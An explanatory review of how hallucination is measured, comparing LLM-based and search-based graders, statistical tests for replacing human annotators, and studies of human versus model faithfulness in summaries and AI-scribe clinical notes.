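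Some graders only compare words. Valjakka and colleagues list several studies that called an answer a hallucination if its word overlap with a reference answer fell below a threshold (0.3 in one study, 0.5 in others). Newer studies often use a language model instead. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) used GPT-4o to label answers in English and Arabic, because the similarity metric in an earlier study had been trained mostly on English text. It then used these labels both to train hallucination detectors and to test them. If GPT-4o makes a systematic mistake in its labels, the detector learns the mistake and the test counts it as correct.

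To validate a grader, researchers have it label a sample that people have also labeled, then count its false alarms (good answers it flags) and misses (hallucinations it passes). Two graders can agree with experts equally often and still give very different hallucination rates, because false alarms raise the rate and misses lower it.

### Seven models grade 900 answers

Valjakka and colleagues ran a thorough validation of this kind for short factual questions. They had three small models each answer 300 questions drawn from three datasets, for a total of 900 answers. One annotator labeled all the answers for factual correctness and found hallucinations in 401, or 45 percent. A second annotator agreed with the first at a kappa of 0.81, which is the benchmark for the graders.

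Seven language models then graded the same answers with differently worded prompts. Under the grounding prompt, any claim that the reference answer didn't support counted as a hallucination, and the models could not use outside knowledge. Under the correctness prompt, correct details missing from the reference did not count as hallucinations. The table gives combined results for all 900 answers, calculated from the published error counts.

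| Grader | Kappa, grounding prompt | Kappa, correctness prompt | Hallucination rate, grounding prompt | Hallucination rate, correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 49% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 86% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.43 | 0.72 | 71% | 44% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.52 | 0.65 | 58% | 42% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.47 | 0.57 | 58% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.51 | 70% | 42% |
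| Llama-3-8B | 0.29 | 0.32 | 57% | 19% |

With the grounding prompt, every grader reported more hallucinations than the annotator. GPT-5.4 reported the most, flagging 381 of the 499 answers that the annotator had passed and missing only four hallucinations. A benchmark using GPT-5.4 with this prompt would have reported a hallucination rate of 86 percent. Rewording the prompt would have lowered the rate to 48 percent for the same answers.

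GPT-5.4 was arguably following the prompt, since an answer like "Paris, on the Seine" fails on grounding when the reference is only "Paris". Claude Opus 4.7 came much closer to the human labels with the same prompt, perhaps because it applied the instruction more loosely. Valjakka and colleagues do not settle the cause. They also had no human labels for grounding, so their results can't show which model grades grounding better.

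A follow-up test supports the idea that true additions caused many of the false alarms. When the researchers removed the extra material from a set of answers, the grounding prompt flagged 23 percent of the correct ones, down from 53 percent. The removal cleared 45 false alarms and created four new ones.

The correctness prompt was also longer and included a decision tree, which alone could have helped. To separate the effect of the definition from that of the format, Valjakka and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a short and a structured version of each prompt. Kappa was 0.71 and 0.74 for the two correctness versions, and 0.41 and 0.31 for the two grounding versions, so the definition mattered more than the format. An even more detailed correctness prompt brought no consistent improvement.

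The definition wasn't enough for the weakest grader, Llama-3-8B. To check that the graders understood their instructions before the main experiment, the researchers tried the correctness prompt on six simple cases, such as a right answer with a false date added. All seven models graded all six correctly. With the same prompt, Llama-3-8B then missed 260 of the 401 hallucinations in the real answers. Testing a grader on a few simple cases is therefore a poor substitute for validating it on realistic answers.

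Methods that don't use a language model as a judge did worse than the best graders. An entailment model, which estimates whether one text implies another, flagged too many answers at its standard setting (863 of 900), which is unsurprising because a one-word reference can hardly imply a whole sentence. ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score, missed about half of the hallucinations, even though the researchers had tuned its threshold on other answers from the same models.

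### Agreement falls as answers get longer

For the narrow task of grading short answers, GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each seem to be nearly as good as another careful person. With the correctness prompt, their kappas with the main annotator were 0.79 to 0.81 on answers that ended normally, compared with 0.83 for the second annotator.

But a length limit had cut off 258 of the answers, and on these the three graders' kappas fell to between 0.53 and 0.58, while the second annotator's fell only to 0.75. The 0.75 is based on only 87 answers and has an interval from 0.61 to 0.86, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

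The broken endings don't fully explain the drop. The three graders disagreed with the main annotator on 4 to 5 percent of answers of up to 32 tokens (the word fragments that models process), but on 18 to 19 percent of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Even those answers are only a paragraph long, so a good result on this test is weak evidence that a model would grade a research report well.

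The human labels are also imperfect. The main annotator's verdicts served as the answer key without adjudication, so some of the errors attributed to the graders must be the annotator's mistakes. The protocol also let annotators use AI tools to help check facts, though not as the sole basis for a label. This could have made the human labels closer to the graders' than fully independent labels would have been.

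### Graders that search the web

A grader of long answers can't rely on a short reference, so it has to find evidence. The best-known grader of this kind is SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024 with a set of long-answer questions called LongFact. A language model first splits an answer into claims that make sense on their own. For each claim, the model writes a Google query and uses the results to write the next one. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim.

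Fan and colleagues point out that SAFE uses only the short snippets on the search results page. It may reject a true claim if the evidence is in a table or footnote, and it may accept a false one if a snippet is ambiguous. Their grader can open web pages and PDFs, and it searches for up to five rounds, stopping when it judges the evidence sufficient. They compared both systems and an OpenAI model with web search against the two students' consensus labels. The first column below covers whether the cited work exists and its details are correct, and the second covers whether the work supports the claim.

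| Comparison | Reference is real | Content is supported |
|---|---|---|
| Student 1 with student 2 | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| SAFE with the consensus | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| OpenAI model with web search, with the consensus | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| *HalluHard* grader with the consensus | 97.0% | 87.9% |

The first row makes the students look worse than they were because it compares them with each other rather than with the consensus. If they settled each disagreement in favor of one student, each student matched the consensus, on average, about 97 percent of the time on references and 96 percent on content. By that standard, the two best automatic graders did as well as a student at spotting fake references, but all three were clearly worse at judging whether a real paper supports a claim, which requires reading the paper.

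The sample has only about 120 claims, so the difference between SAFE and the *HalluHard* grader on content comes to around seven claims. The sample also covers only research questions, although the benchmark includes law and medicine. The results are good evidence that graders still had trouble with content, but weak evidence about which grader was best.

Researchers sometimes validate a modified grader against the original instead of against people. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google searches with Wikipedia searches and compared the number of claims that each version accepted and rejected. The correlation was 0.93 for supported claims but 0.82 for unsupported ones, which are what a hallucination rate counts. These results suggest the change did little harm, but the new version would also make most of SAFE's mistakes. The correlation can also be high when one grader consistently rejects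 more claims than the other.

In 2023, Gilardi and colleagues reported that ChatGPT labelled text better than crowd workers. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, warn that researchers can make a grader look good by comparing it with weak annotators. Beating crowd workers is an achievement if they would otherwise do the job, but it doesn't make a grader "superhuman", since a specialist with time to read the sources may do much better than either. SAFE did not match two postgraduate students on the harder half of their task.

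### Graders at AI companies

AI companies also publish hallucination rates based on automatic grading. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a product that combines a fast model with a slower reasoning model. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares both with older models.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
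|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The reasoning model made nearly as many correct claims per response as o3, so brevity can't explain most of its advantage.

How accurate the percentages are depends on the grader's two error rates. If a share *p* of the claims is really incorrect, and the grader catches a share *s* of those while wrongly flagging a share *f* of the correct claims, then

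reported rate = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a grader catches 80 percent of incorrect claims and wrongly flags 2 percent of correct ones. The older model's reported error rate of 12.7 percent would then correspond to a true rate of 13.7 percent, and the newer model's reported 4.5 percent to a true 3.2 percent. The older model's true error rate would be more than four times the newer one's, rather than about three times. About 43 percent of the claims flagged for the newer model would be correct, even though the grader would judge 97 percent of that model's claims correctly.

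False alarms matter more as models improve, because there are fewer real errors for the grader to find. Readers can't see this problem from a single agreement figure in a validation study. They need both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, preferably for each model, because a grader may be more accurate on some models' writing than on others'.

A simpler approach is to ask questions with known short answers. In a later addendum on sensitive conversations, OpenAI measured hallucination with SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand such questions. Short answers are much easier to grade, but strong models that can search score too high for the test to distinguish them well. Fan and colleagues cite 95.1 percent accuracy for GPT-5's reasoning model with web search and an estimated error rate of about 3 percent in the benchmark itself, so faulty reference answers could account for more than half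 of the model's remaining errors.

### The alternative annotator test

Validation studies produce figures such as a kappa of 0.73, but these don't show whether a grader is good enough to replace a person. Calderon and colleagues proposed a statistical test that gives a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three annotators, who typically label 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the model's labels or that person's labels agree more with the others'.

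For each item, the model's score is the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the model, and the left-out person gets a score in the same way. Let ρ_model be the share of items on which the model scores at least as high as the person, and ρ_person the share on which the person scores at least as high as the model. Ties count for both. The model "wins" against that person if the data show, with statistical significance, that

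ρ_model > ρ_person − ε.

The allowance ε reflects how much cheaper and faster the model is than the human annotators. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators, after a correction for multiple comparisons.

Suppose that three experts and a model each label 100 claims as supported or unsupported:

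| Who disagreed with the rest | Claims |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 78 |
| Only the model | 8 |
| Only Expert A | 5 |
| Only Expert B | 4 |
| Only Expert C | 1 |
| Two against two | 4 |

Leave out Expert A first. The model does better on the five claims where A stood alone, and A does better on the eight where the model stood alone. The other 87 are ties, including the two-against-two splits, where A and the model match the same number of remaining experts. So ρ_model is 0.92 and ρ_person is 0.95. The difference for each claim is 1 if A did better, −1 if the model did better and 0 for a tie, and these differences have a standard deviation of 0.361. The test statistic is

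*t* = (0.95 − 0.92 − 0.20) / (0.361 / √100) = −4.7,

which is far below the roughly −1.7 needed for significance before the correction. The model also wins easily against B and C, so it passes.

The model passes because of the allowance, ε, even though it contradicted a unanimous panel more often than any expert was the lone dissenter. With ε at 0.1, none of the three comparisons would be significant after the correction, and the model would fail. With no allowance, it couldn't beat any of the experts. A pass therefore means that the model is good enough given its price, not that it is as accurate as an expert. Calderon and colleagues set ε to zero for claims that a model outperforms people.

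It also seems odd that experts get the largest allowance. Their time costs the most, so replacing them saves the most money, but people usually hire experts because mistakes would have serious consequences. Calderon and colleagues do say that ε should reflect how serious mistakes would be, and a hospital could reasonably choose a much smaller value.

Calderon and colleagues ran their test on six models from 2024, using ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt, but many individual models failed. Rare labels can distort the test. On SummEval, a set of rated news summaries, people gave 89 percent of the summaries the top score for consistency with the source. Mistral-7B, a weak model, passed on consistency because it also gave the top score most of the time, while other models gave it only about 30 percent of the time. Calderon and colleagues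 suggest giving rare labels more weight in such cases.

The original test requires the same annotators to label every item, which is rarely practical when checking one long document takes hours. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much agreement changes. By default, a model passes if the data show that disagreement rises by less than 10 percent.

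The study tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with the standard prompt, and in 95 with each model's best prompt. The outcome depended mostly on the task. Every model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed on persuasiveness. This is a good reason to validate a grader on the exact task it will do. A pass on another kind of labeling is weak evidence that it can check claims.

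The new version still needs at least three labels per item. Each specialist in *DeepFact* checked reports on their own narrow topics, so getting three labels would have meant recruiting more people for every topic. For cases with only one expert, Calderon and colleagues suggest a test that is much easier to pass, which is whether the model matches that expert better than non-experts do.

### When experts and the grader share an error

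In the worked example, suppose that ten of the 78 claims on which everyone agreed each contain a subtle error that the experts and the model all missed. The test counts these claims as ties, and the model still passes.

A second model that gave the same verdicts, but also caught all ten errors the experts missed, would disagree with every expert on 18 claims instead of eight. The gap between it and Expert A would rise from 0.03 to 0.13, which is still below the allowance of 0.2, but no longer by a statistically significant margin. The same would happen with Experts B and C, so the second model would fail the test even though it is more accurate.

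Calderon and colleagues prove that when the score is the share of matching labels, a grader that always copies the annotators' majority vote gets a perfect result. No grader can therefore score higher by being right when the majority is wrong.

Omar and colleagues simulated annotators and models with a common bias, and models that were less accurate than the annotators still passed their test less than 5 percent of the time. This is reassuring about using the test to choose between a model and another annotator from the same pool. However, Omar and colleagues state that the test can't detect errors that a model shares with the annotators.

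The test can work well where correct answers exist. One of the 20 datasets consists of small photographs with known labels. On this dataset, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But people identified the photographs correctly 94 percent of the time, so there were few human errors for a model to share. *DeepFact*'s specialists missed many of the planted errors, so a grader could much more often agree with the experts and be wrong.

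Hidden test items with known answers can expose some of these shared errors, and so can a slower review of unanimous claims. In the example, rechecking a random 20 of the 78 unanimous claims would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten errors.

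## Do people write more faithful summaries than models?

Datasets for testing summarization software usually include human-written summaries, called reference summaries. Researchers can use these as an author baseline without commissioning new writing. Studies that do this have reached opposite conclusions, partly because reference summaries vary widely in who wrote them and why.

### The early comparisons

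*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) used BBC news articles and the one-sentence summaries BBC journalists wrote for them. Three trained annotators compared each of 500 articles with one journalist's summary and four models' summaries, and highlighted any words the article didn't support. All three highlighted at least one word in common in 76.9 percent of the journalists' summaries and in 73.1 to 79.3 percent of the models' summaries, depending on the model.

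The journalists probably did so badly because they weren't trying to summarize the text that the annotators read. Each "summary" was the first sentence of an article, and the annotators checked it against the rest. A reporter who gives a name or a date in the first sentence has little reason to repeat it. The types of error fit this explanation. Of the journalists' summaries, 73.1 percent added information that the rest of the article lacked, but only 7.4 percent misrepresented something in it, compared with 17 to 20 percent of the models' summaries. Even some of the 7.4 percent may be harmless. Maynez and colleagues give the example of a journalist who writes "President Obama" above an article that mentions both Barack Obama and the presidency but never says that he holds the office.

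The annotators then looked up the models' unsupported statements, and more than 90 percent of the additions were false. Maynez and colleagues did not check the journalists' sentences this way because they were "presumably factual". That assumption is reasonable for the BBC, but without the check, the study doesn't measure how often the journalists' additions were true.

Three years later, Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, concluded that most conventional research on summarization was no longer necessary. They collected 50 new items for each of five tasks, and two graduate students per task compared the summaries in pairs. On every task, the students preferred summaries by GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to the human ones. Other annotators then counted hallucinations, sentence by sentence, in the human summaries and GPT-4's:

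| Task | GPT-4 | Human | Share of human hallucinations that added information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single news articles | 8 | 13 | 62% |
| Groups of news articles | 5 | 62 | 73% |
| English news, summarized in Chinese | 16 | 15 | 33% |
| Dialogue | 5 | 15 | 53% |
| Computer code | 9 | 46 | 89% |

The human summaries contained 151 hallucinations and GPT-4's contained 43. Summaries of groups of articles and of computer code account for 94 of the 108 extra hallucinations in the human summaries. The published shares imply that about 107 of the human hallucinations and 17 of GPT-4's were additions, which Pu and colleagues counted even if they were true because the source didn't contain them. Additions therefore make up roughly five-sixths of the gap. GPT-4 still made fewer statements that conflicted with the source, about 26 compared with about 44 in the human summaries, and most of that difference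 came from the groups of articles.

Some of the summaries labeled human were also partly produced by machine. For the Chinese task, Pu and colleagues translated English reference summaries with Google Translate and had a graduate student correct the result.

The students' preferences are weaker evidence about faithfulness than the hallucination counts, because a reader can prefer a summary for its style. Careful readers may also disagree about which summary is better. *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References* (2023) reports an average agreement of 0.044, close to zero, among its co-authors, who compared pairs of summaries themselves to get more trustworthy results than crowd workers had given. The paper attributes the low agreement to how subjective the choice is when two summaries are similarly good.

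### The 2026 comparison

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* is a direct reply to Pu and colleagues. It compares human reference summaries from five datasets with summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5, which the researchers ran between March and May 2026. For each of 1,820 items, three crowd workers saw the source and six summaries in random order. Nobody told them that a person had written one of the summaries. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six by overall quality.

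The human summaries ranked above each model's 66 to 90 percent of the time. They scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human summaries on coherence.

The range of 66 to 90 percent describes overall quality, not hallucination. A smaller test with 120 items measured faithfulness alone, and the human summaries won 68 percent of pairings on average. They won 74 percent when the models received only a one-sentence instruction, and 64 percent when each model checked and revised its own draft. People stayed ahead in every version, but the size of their lead depended partly on how the researchers used the models.

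The researchers argue that earlier studies favored models because a single overall preference mixes content with fluency. This can't be the whole explanation, since their own raters' overall rankings also favored human-written summaries. But those raters ranked the summaries only after scoring informativeness and faithfulness separately, which may have made them pay more attention to content than Pu and colleagues' students did.

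The study also used four automatic fact-checking methods, including SAFE and FActScore, and people's lead of 0.04 to 0.13 comes from these. The four methods agreed, but all of them used GPT-5.4 to split the text into claims and judge them, so they could easily make the same mistakes. GPT-5.4 was also one of the models being tested.

But favoritism probably doesn't explain the human lead. In another part of the study, the five models scored all the summaries. The published averages imply that GPT-5.4 scored the faithfulness of its own summaries about 0.55 points higher, relative to the human ones, than the other four models did. If it was similarly biased as a fact-checker, the bias should have reduced the human lead over GPT-5.4.

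In the model judges' scores, people's lead on faithfulness in summarizing research papers also grew with the length of the paper, from 0.26 points for the shortest third of papers to 0.57 points for the longest third. This is plausible, since a writer who knows the whole paper can combine distant parts of it, while models tend to miss material in the middle of a long text.

### How the standard changes the result

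The result also depends on whether the checker asks for grounding or for factual correctness. One of the BBC articles in Maynez and colleagues' study shows the difference. It reports that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and that the current mayor would step down "next year", but it doesn't name the year of the election. Here are three invented summaries of it, with the number of claims that pass under each standard:

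| Summary | Source only | Source and outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Goldsmith will be the Conservative candidate for mayor of London in 2016. | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Goldsmith will be the Conservative candidate for mayor of London in 2015. | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Goldsmith will be the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The election took place in 2016. A check against the source alone scores a writer who stated the correct year the same as one who stated the wrong year, and it gives the best score to the writer who left the year out.

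To see how much this costs human writers, the researchers behind *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* ran the four fact-checking methods a second time without web access. The scores below are averages over the four methods:

| Dataset | Human | Average of five models | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSum (Chinese web novels) | 0.843 | 0.780 | 0.063 |
| SciNews (research papers for general readers) | 0.689 | 0.741 | −0.052 |
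| DiverseSumm (groups of news articles) | 0.816 | 0.751 | 0.065 |
| VISTA (recorded conference talks) | 0.798 | 0.734 | 0.064 |
| EurLexSum (European Union law) | 0.850 | 0.787 | 0.063 |

The human summaries fell behind the models' only on SciNews, and they recovered once the checker could use the web again. The researchers conclude that the writers had added accurate background. *SciNews* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the summaries as news articles from the website Science X. The papers' authors or their institutions supply these articles, and editors revise them. Science news of this kind often includes explanations that aren't in the paper, which is consistent with the researchers' conclusion.

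But the recovery is weaker evidence than it looks, because these articles are themselves on the web. A fact-checker that searches for evidence about a claim from a Science X article may find that same article and count the claim as supported. The same could happen with published abstracts and official summaries of EU law, but not with a model's new summary, which has no web page. The study describes no step to keep such pages out of the search results. The source-only scores may therefore be the better evidence, even though they are unfair to writers who add background. On those scores, people still do better than models on four datasets.

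The human raters were instructed to check each claim against the source first, and to consult outside references for widely accepted general knowledge. Their "faithfulness" scores therefore measure a mix of grounding in the source and factual correctness.

A statement can also pass a source-only check without being well founded. As a case study, the researchers had the five models write abstracts of the paper itself and found eight errors. Claude, for example, named the wrong agreement statistic and counted eight linguistic measures instead of seven. The researchers' own abstract has neither error, but it says that human summaries are more reliable "particularly for claims involving reasoning or synthesis". The paper reports no fact-checking scores for different kinds of claims, yet a source-only check would probably pass this statement because the paper's introduction makes a similar one.

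### Who wrote the human summaries?

The "human" summaries in these five datasets were produced in very different ways, and some were written with help from models. For the Chinese novels in *CNNSum* (Wei, Yan and colleagues, 2024), commercial language models first wrote a synopsis of each chapter. A team of 23 experts then chose the important events, resolved conflicts with the models' help, and rewrote the material in their own words. The comparison on this dataset is therefore between newer models working alone and people working with older models.

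The human summaries for DiverseSumm are harder to account for. *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* (Huang, Laban and colleagues, 2023) introduced the dataset, which contains 245 news stories with ten articles each. Its references are lists of questions and answers that GPT-3.5-Turbo generated and people validated. The 2026 study says that its human summaries came from the original datasets, but it doesn't explain how it turned these lists into written summaries.

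*What Is That Talk About?* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) describes VISTA, a dataset that pairs recordings of conference talks with the abstracts of the papers being presented. The abstracts matched the talks better than the models' summaries did. This is surprising because the people who wrote the abstracts were summarizing their papers, and they knew far more about their work than they could say in a talk of about seven minutes. One possible reason is that the researchers told the models to use the speakers' slides but gave the fact-checkers only a transcript. A model that correctly copied a number from a slide could lose a point if the speaker never said it aloud.

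EurLexSum comes closest to an ordinary summarization task. *A Comprehensive Survey on Legal Summarization* (2025) describes it as a set of EU legal acts with human-written summaries in each of the EU's 24 official languages. People's lead here was about the same as on the other datasets where they were ahead, so the unusual origins of the other reference summaries probably don't explain the whole result.

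### Freshly written summaries

The study's best author baseline is also its smallest. The researchers hired 81 crowd workers to write 120 new summaries, 24 for each dataset, from the same instructions that the models received. The workers had up to two hours per summary and could consult references such as Wikipedia, but they weren't allowed to use AI. Since the summaries were new, no model could have seen them in training.

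The human lead grew on every dataset. On faithfulness it averaged 0.39 points, compared with 0.34 for the original references on the same items, and the lead on informativeness grew by a similar amount. With only 24 summaries per dataset, the increase in any one dataset could easily be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain increases on both measures in all five.

The researchers take the increase as a sign that models had seen some of the original references, which would have made the models look better than they are. They may be right, but a simpler explanation is that the new writers were following the instructions, while the people who wrote the original references had never seen those instructions and were writing for other purposes.

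Some of the workers are very unlikely to have read everything they summarized. The instructions for novels warn that a text may exceed 100,000 characters, and most people need over three hours to read that much Chinese. These workers may have skimmed or broken the rule against using AI. But AI help would probably have made their summaries more like the models', so it doesn't easily explain why the workers' summaries scored higher.

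The raters had the same problem with long texts, and they were crowd workers rather than specialists in law or science. To qualify, they had to score summaries much as an expert did on a set of 20 items, and only 167 of 787 candidates passed. Each dataset had a single expert, so if that expert preferred human writing, the test would have selected raters who did too. The raters also gave each summary a single faithfulness score, and the audits in *Averaging Bias* showed that such overall labels can hide unfaithful sentences.

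These weaknesses matter most for the fresh summaries, because the study reports only ratings for them. It would be a much stronger test of whether people write more faithful summaries than models if specialists with time to read the sources checked the same 120 summaries claim by claim.

### Grounding in conversation summaries

None of those five datasets contains conversations. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) evaluates 28 models' summaries of 1,800 conversations from 13 existing datasets. The conversations include customer service chats, medical consultations, meetings and film scripts. Using only the conversation as evidence, an automatic checker found support for 91.0 to 96.4 percent of the facts in the summaries, depending on the model.

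Most models were least faithful when summarizing everyday chats, the shortest conversations. GPT-5 scored 93.1 percent on these and 98.2 percent on meetings, which are nearly 50 times as long on average. So a long source doesn't by itself make a strong model's summary less faithful, even though the human lead on research papers grew as the papers got longer.

Letting a model reason before writing made its summaries more complete but not more faithful. One large Qwen3 model scored 95.3 percent on faithfulness without reasoning and 93.9 percent with it.

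The checker, DeepSeek-V3.2, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported facts) of 87.1 percent against graduate students' labels. It flagged only 3.6 percent of GPT-5's facts, so it can't have wrongly flagged many supported ones. If its balanced accuracy was the same for GPT-5, it must have missed at least a fifth of the unsupported facts. The true error rates could therefore be somewhat higher than the published ones, and small differences between models are hard to trust.

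These scores are much better than the models' source-only averages of 0.73 to 0.79 in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, but the two studies used different material and checkers, so the gap isn't evidence that models are more faithful with conversations. To find out whether people would do even better, researchers would need to give them the models' one-line instruction and check their summaries in the same way.

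## Do clinicians' notes contain fewer invented details than AI notes?

Medicine suits this comparison because clinicians routinely write visit notes and discharge summaries, and AI products now draft the same documents. Researchers therefore don't have to borrow text that people wrote for another purpose, as the summarization studies did. Reviewers can also check both versions against the same visit recording or patient record.

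But clinicians often know things that the source leaves out. A doctor who examined the patient may correctly write down something that nobody said aloud, and a reviewer with only the recording will find no support for it. This seems to affect the results a great deal. In two studies, human writers who had only heard recordings wrote notes that did better than AI notes on invented details. In two others, the writers had seen the patients, and their text did no better than the AI text.

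### Rating a clinical note

Most of the studies of visit notes use a version of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9). Clinicians rate a note from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely") on nine qualities: whether it is up to date, accurate, thorough, useful, organized, comprehensible, succinct, synthesized (showing an understanding of the patient's condition) and internally consistent. Its developers tested it on hospital admission notes in 2012. The PDQI-9 has no item for hallucination.

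Researchers have since added questions about hallucination. Foo, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human documentation*, replaced "up to date" with "free from hallucination" and "free from bias", which gives ten items and a maximum of 50 points. On their scale, a note is free from hallucination only if reviewers can verify everything in it against the transcript, which is the grounding criterion. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, asked reviewers whether any inaccuracies came from hallucinated content. This yes-or-no question is closer to factual correctness, since a true detail that is missing from the transcript isn't an inaccuracy.

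The total score shows very little about hallucination. On the 50-point version, a note with the lowest mark for hallucination and full marks for everything else would still score 46.

### Ninety-seven recorded visits

Palm and colleagues tested Suki, an AI scribe (software that listens to a visit and drafts the note). All five authors list the company as an affiliation. They used real visits from October 2024 in general medicine, pediatrics, obstetrics and gynecology, orthopedics and cardiology. For each specialty, one physician who had not attended the visits wrote notes from the same recordings and transcripts the software used. Two clinicians from the specialty then reviewed both notes for each visit without knowing that a person had written one of them.

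| | Physicians' notes | AI notes |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination marked | 20% | 31% |
| Accurate | 4.13 | 3.98 |
| Thorough | 3.80 | 4.22 |
| Succinct | 4.40 | 3.72 |
| Average of all ten rated items | 4.25 | 4.20 |
| Preferred by reviewers | 39% | 47% |

The reviewers preferred the AI notes more often even though they marked more hallucinations in them, so preference doesn't reliably indicate grounding here either. The physicians' 20 percent is surprisingly high for people who could replay the recording.

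Some of the gap in hallucinations may come from length, since reviewers found the AI notes more thorough and much less succinct, and longer texts have more chances for error. If every claim carried the same risk, the AI notes would need about 66 percent more claims than the physicians' notes for hallucinations to appear in 31 percent of AI notes and 20 percent of physicians' notes. Reviewers marked whole notes rather than individual claims, so the results can't show how much of the gap is due to length.

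The p-value for the gap, 0.01, is probably too low. A simple calculation gives about that value if all 194 reviews of each kind of note are treated as independent. But each note had two reviewers, and if they nearly always agreed, the second review added little information. If each note is counted once, giving 97 of each kind, the same gap would have a p-value of about 0.08.

To measure how well the reviewers agreed, Palm and colleagues used a statistic called *r*_WG:

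*r*_WG = 1 − *s*² / σ²

Here *s*² is the variance of the reviewers' scores for a note, and σ² is the variance expected if every rating were equally likely. The average for the hallucination question was 0.94, which Palm and colleagues describe as high agreement. However, σ² is 0.25 for a yes-or-no question and 2 for a five-point scale, and Palm and colleagues don't specify which value they used. The reviewers must have agreed on at least 94 percent of the notes if σ² was 0.25, but they could have disagreed on a quarter of the notes or more if it was 2.

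### Five acted visits and eleven products

In April 2026 the *Annals of Internal Medicine* published a result that was much worse for AI. Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals and clinics for US military veterans, recorded five acted primary care visits. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, including physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers, wrote notes from the recordings, and 30 raters scored them without knowing which were which. The Hospitalist reports that each visit had three human notes, 11 AI notes and six raters, who used a ten-item PDQI-9 with the same two added items as the Australian study.

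Human notes scored higher on every visit. Awesome Capital's *Physicians Beat AI Scribes on Clinical Note Quality, Study Shows* (2026), a blog's copy of a news report, gives the average scores out of 50:

| Visit | Difficulty in the recording | Human notes | AI notes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back pain | Background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 | 23.5 |
| Chest pain | Masks | 42.2 | 34.8 | 7.4 |
| Heart failure, with a nurse | None | 38.4 | 32.8 | 5.6 |
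| Pharmacy visit | Patient's accent | 39.6 | 36.3 | 3.3 |
| New patient | Both speakers' accents | 41.8 | 38.7 | 3.1 |

The gaps on the two visits with accents were not statistically significant. Averaged over all the visits, AI notes scored 0.9 points lower than clinicians' notes on the five-point scale for freedom from hallucination. This difference was significant, but it was close to the average gap per item, which the scores in the table imply was about 0.86 points. Some of the 0.9 may therefore reflect the raters' low opinion of the whole note rather than a count of invented details.

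The back pain visit accounts for more than half of the total gap between human and AI notes. Without it, the average gap per item would fall from 0.86 to 0.49 points. The published accounts don't give hallucination scores by visit, so it is unclear whether the AI scribes invented much when the audio was clear.

Noise could well explain the back pain result, especially as the human notes for that visit scored higher than those for any other, but the researchers didn't record the same visit with and without noise, so other features of the visit could have contributed. Poor sound can't explain the whole difference between human and AI notes, because the gap was larger on the heart failure visit, which had no added difficulty, than on either visit with accents. Reports also differ on whether the noisy visit involved masks. Melillo (2026), covering Reddy's conference talk, says it did, while NEJM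 Clinician lists one visit with noise and another with masks.

### Why did the VHA study find a much larger gap?

Human notes did better than AI notes on hallucination in both studies, but the quality gap was 0.05 points per item in Palm and colleagues' study and 0.86 in the VHA study. Most of that difference comes from the AI notes, which averaged 4.20 per item in the first study and about 3.3 in the second, while human notes averaged 4.25 and about 4.1. The items and raters were not identical, but better human writers at the VHA seem unlikely to explain the larger gap.

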